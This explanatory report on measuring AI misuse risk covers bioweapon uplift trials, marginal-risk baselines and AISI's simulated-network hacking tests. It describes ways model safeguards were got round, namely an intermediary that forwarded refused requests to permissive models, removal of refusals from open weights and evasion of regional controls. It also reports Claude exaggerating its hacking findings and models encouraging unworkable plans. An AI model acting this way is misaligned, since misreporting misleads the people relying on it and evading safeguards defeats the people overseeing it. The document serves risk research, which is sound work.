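This version of the formula keeps the number of attempts fixed, but AI may change that too. If software also did the talking and the gang made 50,000 calls, it would steal $3.75 million, compared with $500,000 before it had AI. Most of the $3.25 million in added harm would come from the extra calls. An experiment that measured only how convincing the voice was would miss the effect of those calls.

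For catastrophic misuse, the number of attempts is usually the least known of the three terms. Researchers can measure how much a model helps volunteers with at least some of the steps, and they can roughly estimate from past epidemics how many people a disease could kill. But almost nobody has tried to start a pandemic, and the few known cases are little help in estimating how many more people would try if it became easier.

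*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice, and then estimating what AI adds. This should work much better for online fraud, which happens every day, than for engineered pandemics.

The expected harm depends heavily on the missing figure, the number of attempts. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.78% to 1.4%, as in the table's second row, and that a success would kill a million people. The expected added harm is about 625 deaths a year if there is one attempt every ten years, and about 62,500 if there are ten attempts a year. Amodei fears that many people have the motive to kill millions but lack the skill, while Transformer points out how few trained biologists have ever tried. Both claims are about the number of attempts,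 so an experiment on a model's abilities can't settle the disagreement.

### Compared with what?

How much a new model changes the chance of success depends on what it is compared with. An analyst can compare it with a world that has no modern AI, or with the most dangerous models people can already get. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which comparison they used.

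*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model added beyond competitors' models. Such a policy could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that keeping stricter safeguards in that situation would do little to reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

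*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar moral objection. It imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether a second, equally careless laboratory would make this acceptable. It obviously wouldn't, but a proper calculation of marginal risk leads to the same conclusion about both laboratories. Each one's accidents come on top of the other's, so together they have about a 2% chance each month of starting a pandemic.

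If a criminal would simply use whichever of two AI models was available, taking one away would prevent nothing, and its marginal risk would be close to zero. The companies' argument is strong for misuse of that kind. It is weaker where the harm grows with the number of users, as with bad medical advice, or where someone can combine two models to do what neither could do alone. It also requires a company to judge a rival's model and safeguards accurately, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have the information to do so.

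Even accurate comparisons can hide a growing danger if each new model becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose every release makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the release before it. If the chance of success starts at 0.78%, the first release adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, which a company could reasonably call immaterial. After 25 releases, the chance would be 0.78% × 1.1²⁵, or about 8.5%, although no company would have reported an increase of more than 10% over the previous release.

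*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release by the last one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the image of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to a boil.

### From gpt-oss to Beam

Open-weight developers have made several such comparisons. In August 2025 OpenAI trained its gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before deciding whether to release it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) found that the resulting model might be marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines concluded that its Inkling model was unlikely to add material risk beyond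 that of existing open-weight models.

Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, announced its Beam model on October 5, 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", which the company defines as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. The existing models Reflection used for comparison in its assessment included gpt-oss and Inkling.

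Part of the evidence came from a trial in which Reflection recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model and doing no laboratory work. A specialist scored the plans on 14 weighted elements and on how far each plan got through the sequence of stages before it failed.

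The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection says the result is not statistically significant and treats it as only one piece of evidence, but still concludes that neither model materially helps novices towards a biological weapon.

The trial can't support that conclusion, because Reflection describes no group that worked without AI. The person who scored 56 might have done as well with a search engine, or might have scored zero without Kimi K3. Whether AI made the difference for that person matters more than the medians, because if many people try, the danger comes from the rare one who succeeds. Scoring well on paper is also far from making a working virus. With so few volunteers, one unusual person can determine the average.

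Beam's low scores may also reflect its refusals more than its knowledge. In a separate test, it refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the refusals out of it, so a trial of the original Beam may understate what a modified copy would do.

Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models but less than a point ahead of the next. It therefore adds almost nothing to what the other models offer. But all 13 scored above 31%, which the test's designers say is enough to beat the typical expert biologist. This is a large change in what an amateur can look up compared with a world without AI, though the test doesn't show whether the amateur could do the work.

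Reflection's comparison does help with the decision the company faced, which was whether to release Beam. Kimi K3 was already available and nobody can recall the copies, so withholding Beam would have done little to stop an attacker who could use Kimi K3 instead. A comparison with a fixed point in the past would have counted knowledge that a dozen other models already offered as a risk added by Beam.

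But a government deciding whether to stockpile vaccines or tighten controls on synthetic DNA needs to know how much all these models together have changed what people can do since they had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes fixed historical standards from marginal comparisons, and a developer can report both. To do so in its trial, Reflection would have needed to recruit a third group and give it a search engine.

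## Does AI make biological weapons easier to build?

Biological attacks are rare because very few people want to carry one out, and those who do seldom have the expertise, money and equipment. David Manheim, who founded a group that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind. He said that most people are busy and don't want to commit it.

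AI could increase the number of people both willing and able to start an epidemic without making anyone more violent. Suppose one person in a million would like to start an epidemic and one in a thousand has the skill. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, about eight people on Earth have both. If AI raised the share of people with the skill to one in a hundred, about 80 would have both. The risk therefore depends a lot on *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers have measured uplift using written plans, difficult questions and, in one large study, laboratory work by novices.

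### Plans on paper

In early 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study in which people planned a biological attack without carrying out any part of it. RAND's researchers, Mouton, Lucas and Guest, had 36 experts, students and novices draw up plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet. They found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another.

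OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily have been due to chance.

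These results gave fair reason to doubt the alarm about the chatbots of the time, but they were not strong evidence that chatbots give no extra help, because small studies often miss modest effects. RAND's participants also used public models, which refused some requests, while OpenAI's study used a research version that refused fewer.

By contrast, another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concludes that three models from the same year could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. It describes conversations in which the models gave what its authors judged to be accurate guidance through a difficult piece of laboratory virology.

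Both RAND findings could be right. Mouton and colleagues measured how much a model helped beyond what was already on the internet, whereas the later work tested whether a model's guidance was correct. Correct guidance adds little if people can find it elsewhere. The people judging the guidance in the later work could also tell good answers from bad ones, which a novice often can't do.

### Questions that experts get wrong

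The best-known benchmark in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Its 322 questions are about what went wrong in an experiment or how to fix it. To get one right, you have to pick out every true statement from a list. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who each answered some of the questions averaged 22%. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

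A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but a novice may not know what to ask it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people using models from 2025. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, with AI for some tasks and without it for others. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without it. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

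The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by a smaller factor. It more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, and experts averaged 22%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these results don't show that the novices had become better virologists.

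AI made no clear difference on one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem. Participants with AI scored 53%, and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on, and they suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, much of a model's value to a novice is in finding sources. The researchers also left out part of the instructions for that task by mistake, which makes the comparison less reliable.

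The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. People will probably get better at using these tools, so uplift could grow even if the models stopped improving. Safeguards did little to stop the participants, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting round them.

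*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents instead of asking them questions. The leading models matched or beat human experts at tasks that combine biology and programming. In one laboratory test, a model wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which then assembled DNA. However, an amateur working in secret is unlikely to own such a robot.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Until 2026, published studies of novices doing hands-on biology had involved no more than ten people each. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger randomized trial. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned who could use AI.

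The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

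Over eight weeks the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety rules but no techniques. They knew what they had to produce but had to work out the method themselves, including which items to request from a stock list that contained things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

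Together, the five tasks were a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked only with a harmless one. Hong and colleagues had announced beforehand that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

| Measure | Internet and AI | Internet only |
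|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and superforecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core task that most people managed | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Of the observed differences in the table, only the last is statistically significant, and that comparison excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

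Because so few people in either group completed the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They therefore looked for smaller signs of progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. An early lead, even a lucky one, would carry through the rest of the task.

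Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, using a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Under the model, there is about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32. If 6.6% of novices would finish with the internet alone, about 8.7% would finish with AI, or about two more people in every hundred.

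Joe Torres, one of the study's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, another senior author, said that nobody should dismiss the success of some novices. Torres is right about the models of mid-2025, because the trial makes it unlikely that they turned beginners into competent virologists. Righetti's point is about how hard the work is. Five people succeeded without AI, which suggests that laboratory work is less of a barrier than many had supposed, but is not evidence that chatbots made it easier.

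However, none of the nine successful participants made a virus from start to finish. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, separated the tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would not have that help, but could take longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than a student paid by the hour. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

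In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future repeat of the trial found a larger effect, a fivefold uplift, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. They evidently think that laboratory skill is only part of what stops attackers. But the same forecasters had expected AI to more than double the number of people who finished the core tasks, so their judgment in this field deserves some caution.

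### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

The novices may have failed because written advice can't teach manual skills, in which case a better chatbot would make little difference. Or they may have failed because the advice was wrong, which the next release could fix.

Hong and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show a procedure rather than only describe it. People who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. But the models also often gave wrong answers in one core task, which involved choosing the right components on a computer before combining them in the laboratory. This was the only task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

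*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines that task more closely. The three researchers and a colleague, working for SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 had requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so it looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

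The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, and then combined the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right components, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. So 17 people had failed after making the right choices, rather than the 44 originally counted. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

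Rodriguez and colleagues say that hands-on success could be as high as 41%. If everyone who requested materials had made the right choices and then done equally well at the bench, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who avoided the mistakes on the computer may also have been more careful workers. Only four of the 12 completed all three core tasks, so correct advice on this task alone would not have been enough for the other eight.

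The reanalysis is still good evidence that the trial understated what novices could do with accurate advice. Torres himself told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 cope much better with badly written questions and no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled the participants. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

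That finding is about the models' answers, and nobody seems to have published a trial in which novices used 2026 models in a *wet lab*, where people do physical biological work. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but the results don't appear to be out yet. For now, the claim that present models substantially help novices do lab work is a reasonable prediction that no experiment has confirmed.

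### How long does it take to learn?

Sceptics have long relied on tacit knowledge, or practical skill, as a barrier to biological weapons. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They and four others at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, estimate how long each takes to learn:

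- Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one.
- Following a procedure in the right order, and recognising common failures, takes weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that teenagers have done genetic experiments at home.

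But students usually learn with teachers beside them, in a laboratory that someone else has stocked and maintained. Participants in the Active Site trial had no teacher, and 144 of the 153 failed to complete the core tasks in about 156 hours. However, more than half of each group managed the task that the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. These results support Jia and colleagues on single skills and the sceptics on combining several.

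Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper adds that textbooks alone can't teach the essential skill of knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it. Jia and colleagues agree that learning to diagnose the hardest failures takes years, but they dispute whether an attacker would need that skill. This is difficult to settle in public because a convincing answer would have to describe the simplest route to a weapon.

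The Virology Capabilities Test measures skill at diagnosing failed experiments, and models do better on it than most specialists. If a person can learn the manual skills in weeks and a model can supply the judgment, that might be enough to build a biological weapon. The trial is evidence against this as of mid-2025, because novices couldn't get reliable help from models that scored well on such tests.

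Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people who worked in cold war weapons programmes, argues that AI might not make biological weapons easier to build. She says in Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help won't know when it is giving bad advice. Her argument gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes, but it still matters because one unnoticed error can waste weeks of work.

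Experts quoted in *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an October 2026 report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, still thought that AI could not make it easy for an ordinary person to build a biological weapon. One of them, the security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro, said that having the recipe is different from being able to carry it out. He also warned that AI is making a lack of expertise less of a barrier.

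### People who already know some biology

A novice needs help with almost everything, but a trained biologist might need it with only one or two steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more from AI than students did, which fits this, but neither gain was statistically significant.

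The Active Site trial found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more from AI. But it tested this on only one task, and everyone in the trial was nearly a beginner, so it provides very little evidence about graduates. There seems to be no published wet-lab trial of AI with experienced biologists. Torres says the field doesn't have good data on whether AI helps experts or "AI power users", people skilled at getting the most out of models, the most.

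Most of the evidence on how much AI helps experts comes from AI companies. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better procedures for complex virology than colleagues with only the internet. Yet every procedure contained critical errors that would have made it fail. In another test, Anthropic asked experts to use Mythos to devise a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Even the best plans were flawed, and one evaluator said some of the model's suggestions "would actually guarantee failure". The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

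These tests assess only written text. A flawed procedure would fail if somebody followed it blindly, but a competent biologist might notice the problem after the first failure and correct it. The tests can't show how often that would happen.

Companies use tests like these to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices serious help. Anthropic's trials had found notable uplift in novices' planning of how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues say this finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level. Being unable to rule out serious help is a good reason to take precautions, but it is weak evidence that novices can now build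 such weapons.

Anthropic assesses the risk of novel chemical and biological weapons separately from the risk of existing types. AI help with a known weapon would let more people do what some experts can already do, while help with a new one might let experts cause harm that nobody can cause today. Testing whether a novice can follow established methods gives almost no information about the second risk.

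Concern about new weapons centres on biological design tools, models trained on genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs worked as viruses that attack bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Those viruses may be useful in medicine. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks that present chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk but that specialised models could change this, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis.

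These tools currently help mostly people who understand them. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results. An AI agent that ran the tools and explained their output would remove some of that difficulty. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents and design tools may have combined capabilities that testing each separately would miss.

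An AI that carries out a biological attack by itself would be a much larger step. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (Homeland Security News Wire, October 2026) says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a weapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen.

### What were the scientists using Claude for?

GZERO Media's statement that military researchers tried to use Claude "to create bioweapons" is stronger than what Anthropic claimed. If true, it would be more alarming than any experiment. The statement traces back to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company said that the scientists' work in its five cases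 "could support" the development of such weapons, but that it could not "assert that they intended harm".

The military connection comes from one of the five cases. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for gain-of-function research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the request in May 2026. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute.

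So there is evidence that people linked to a military institute sought help with funding for dangerous research, but not that they were building a weapon. The evidence doesn't rule this out either, since a government that wanted a weapon could describe its work in the same way. Anthropic warns that legitimate uses can give bad actors "plausible deniability".

The scientists' behaviour is only a partial guide to their intentions. They got round controls that keep people in certain regions from using Claude, but a scientist in one of those regions would have to do that to use Claude for any research. They also disguised the purpose of their work, which is more suspicious. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the names of people, institutions and countries partly because it was unsure what the scientists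 were trying to do. Withholding the names is fair to scientists who may be innocent, but it prevents outsiders from checking the company's account.

The cases show that trained people find the models useful for sensitive work. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to plan studies, analyse data and write. Anthropic's filters had blocked this person from using its most capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity. But nobody knows how much of this work the scientists would have done without AI, so the cases can't be used to measure uplift.

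They also show the limits of one company's safeguards. The grant application came through an intermediary that sent requests to more permissive models when Claude refused them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back under new identities.

### From the idea to the attack

Almost all the evidence concerns the middle of the pathway, learning the science and doing the laboratory work. The Active Site trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and estimates of what these would cost differ widely. Hindustan Times says the basic toolkits sell online for a few hundred dollars, while the experts in Lianhe Zaobao's report put the equipment and materials at tens of thousands.

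No public experiment has shown whether AI helps people make a disease-causing virus or bacterium, or produce enough of it for a weapon. Researchers use harmless organisms as substitutes, and dangerous ones may behave differently. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than their production, and most tests of AI cover only design and production.

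Some of these gaps will be hard to fill, because making parts of a biological weapon to see whether AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers at Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous genetic sequences and tested whether suppliers' checks would catch them, but didn't make any of the sequences after being warned that doing so might look like developing a weapon. Governments may be better placed to do such research safely. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products the lab will presumably have to judge.

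| Step | Evidence that AI helps | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding the science | Novices with AI gave more than three times as many right answers | Supported |
| Writing a workable plan | Experts wrote better procedures with AI, but all contained critical errors | Some help supported; a workable plan doubtful |
| Laboratory work by a novice | Little or modest help from mid-2025 models; 2026 models give better advice | Large uplift doubtful for 2025 models, unmeasured for 2026 models |
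| Laboratory work by a trained biologist | Companies' written tests and scientists' use of Claude, but no wet-lab trial | Unmeasured |
| Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory | The main trial supplied both | Unmeasured |
| Making a dangerous organism in quantity | No public experiment | Unmeasured |
| Releasing it effectively | Very little public research | Unmeasured |

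## Does AI make damaging cyberattacks easier?

Hacking is much easier to study than biological weapons because criminals and spies break into computers every day, while very few people have ever tried to start an epidemic. Researchers can also let an AI attack a copy of a company's network and see how far it gets, whereas they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. Real attacks leave traces in logs, police reports and insurance claims, but these often don't show whether a person or an AI was directing the attack.

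Much of the best test evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI has run the same tests of hacking skill since 2023, so it can compare new models with old ones. In 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level tasks, which are for someone with one to three years' experience. By 2025 they completed about half, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British science ministry (DSIT). No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

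### Three simulated networks

Each of those tasks tests one skill, but a real intruder has to carry out dozens of actions in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

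AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack on this network, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from May for a later version of the model and for Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

The hardest of the three networks belongs to a fictional company that does secret commercial research. The designers gave it stronger protection than The Last Ones and, unlike in that network, planted no route for the attacker to find. AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

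| Simulated network | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
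| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform similarly. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as three against six more than a third of the time. The difference on Zero Energy, however, is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but it never completed the harder network.

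Small gains in reliability can greatly increase the chance that a long attack succeeds. If one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 96.3% chance of success at each of the 32 steps would finish about 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about 60% of the time. Real models can go back and try again, so this calculation is only rough, but it helps explain how a model that gets stuck halfway can be followed within months by one that takes over the network.

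The attacks were also cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a successful attack on Zero Energy typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and took about 15 hours. With GPT-6 Astra, it cost $429 and took about 43 hours. Experts had spent five months building the network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to remain a challenge "for much longer", according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

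The security firm Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unreported flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### How long a task can a model complete?

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

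Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tests are poorly suited to telling which. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

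Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* denies that there was a sudden jump. It points out that in early 2025 a team of researchers predicted that models' scores on a software-engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, and was roughly right. But a score that can't go above 100% is a poor way to detect a leap, and writing software isn't the same as breaking into it. AISI's evidence is more relevant. Even if the Forum is right that progress has been steady, a doubling every few months gives defenders very little time.

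### An intruder nobody was watching for

The biggest omission from these simulations is a defender who responds to the attack. The Last Ones had no security staff, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI to detect and remove the intruder. At a real company, someone may cut off a hacker's access after only a few detectable mistakes.

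Zero Energy was easier than a real target in other ways too. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and it had turned off a standard Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no login details, but the result is evidence about what an intruder can do once inside a network.

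Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

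Both judgments can be right, because targets differ greatly. The simulation is more like a small manufacturer with one overworked technician than a bank with a night shift of analysts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that compares AI agents with human hackers, concludes that the simpler tests are now too easy for models and that future tests probably need live defenders. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

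AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, only what they could do alone. A skilled hacker might get much further by steering the model past its mistakes, or might gain little because he could already do the work.

### Anthropic's account of a spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. It also admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its findings, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work.

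Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had left out the technical traces these reports usually include, like the internet addresses the attackers used. Other companies need those traces to look for the same attackers in their own systems, and outsiders could have used them to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic didn't name the victims either. Some critics added that the attackers had relied mainly on widely available hacking tools, and doubted that Claude had done much that older automation couldn't.

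The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret even if it is accurate, because the share of the work the AI did doesn't show how much the operation depended on people. If a burglar picks the street, chooses the house and decides what to take, an assistant who tries 900 door handles has done most of the work, but the burglary still depended on the burglar. By Anthropic's own account, people made the most important decisions, so the AI saved them a lot of labour but did not spy on its own initiative.

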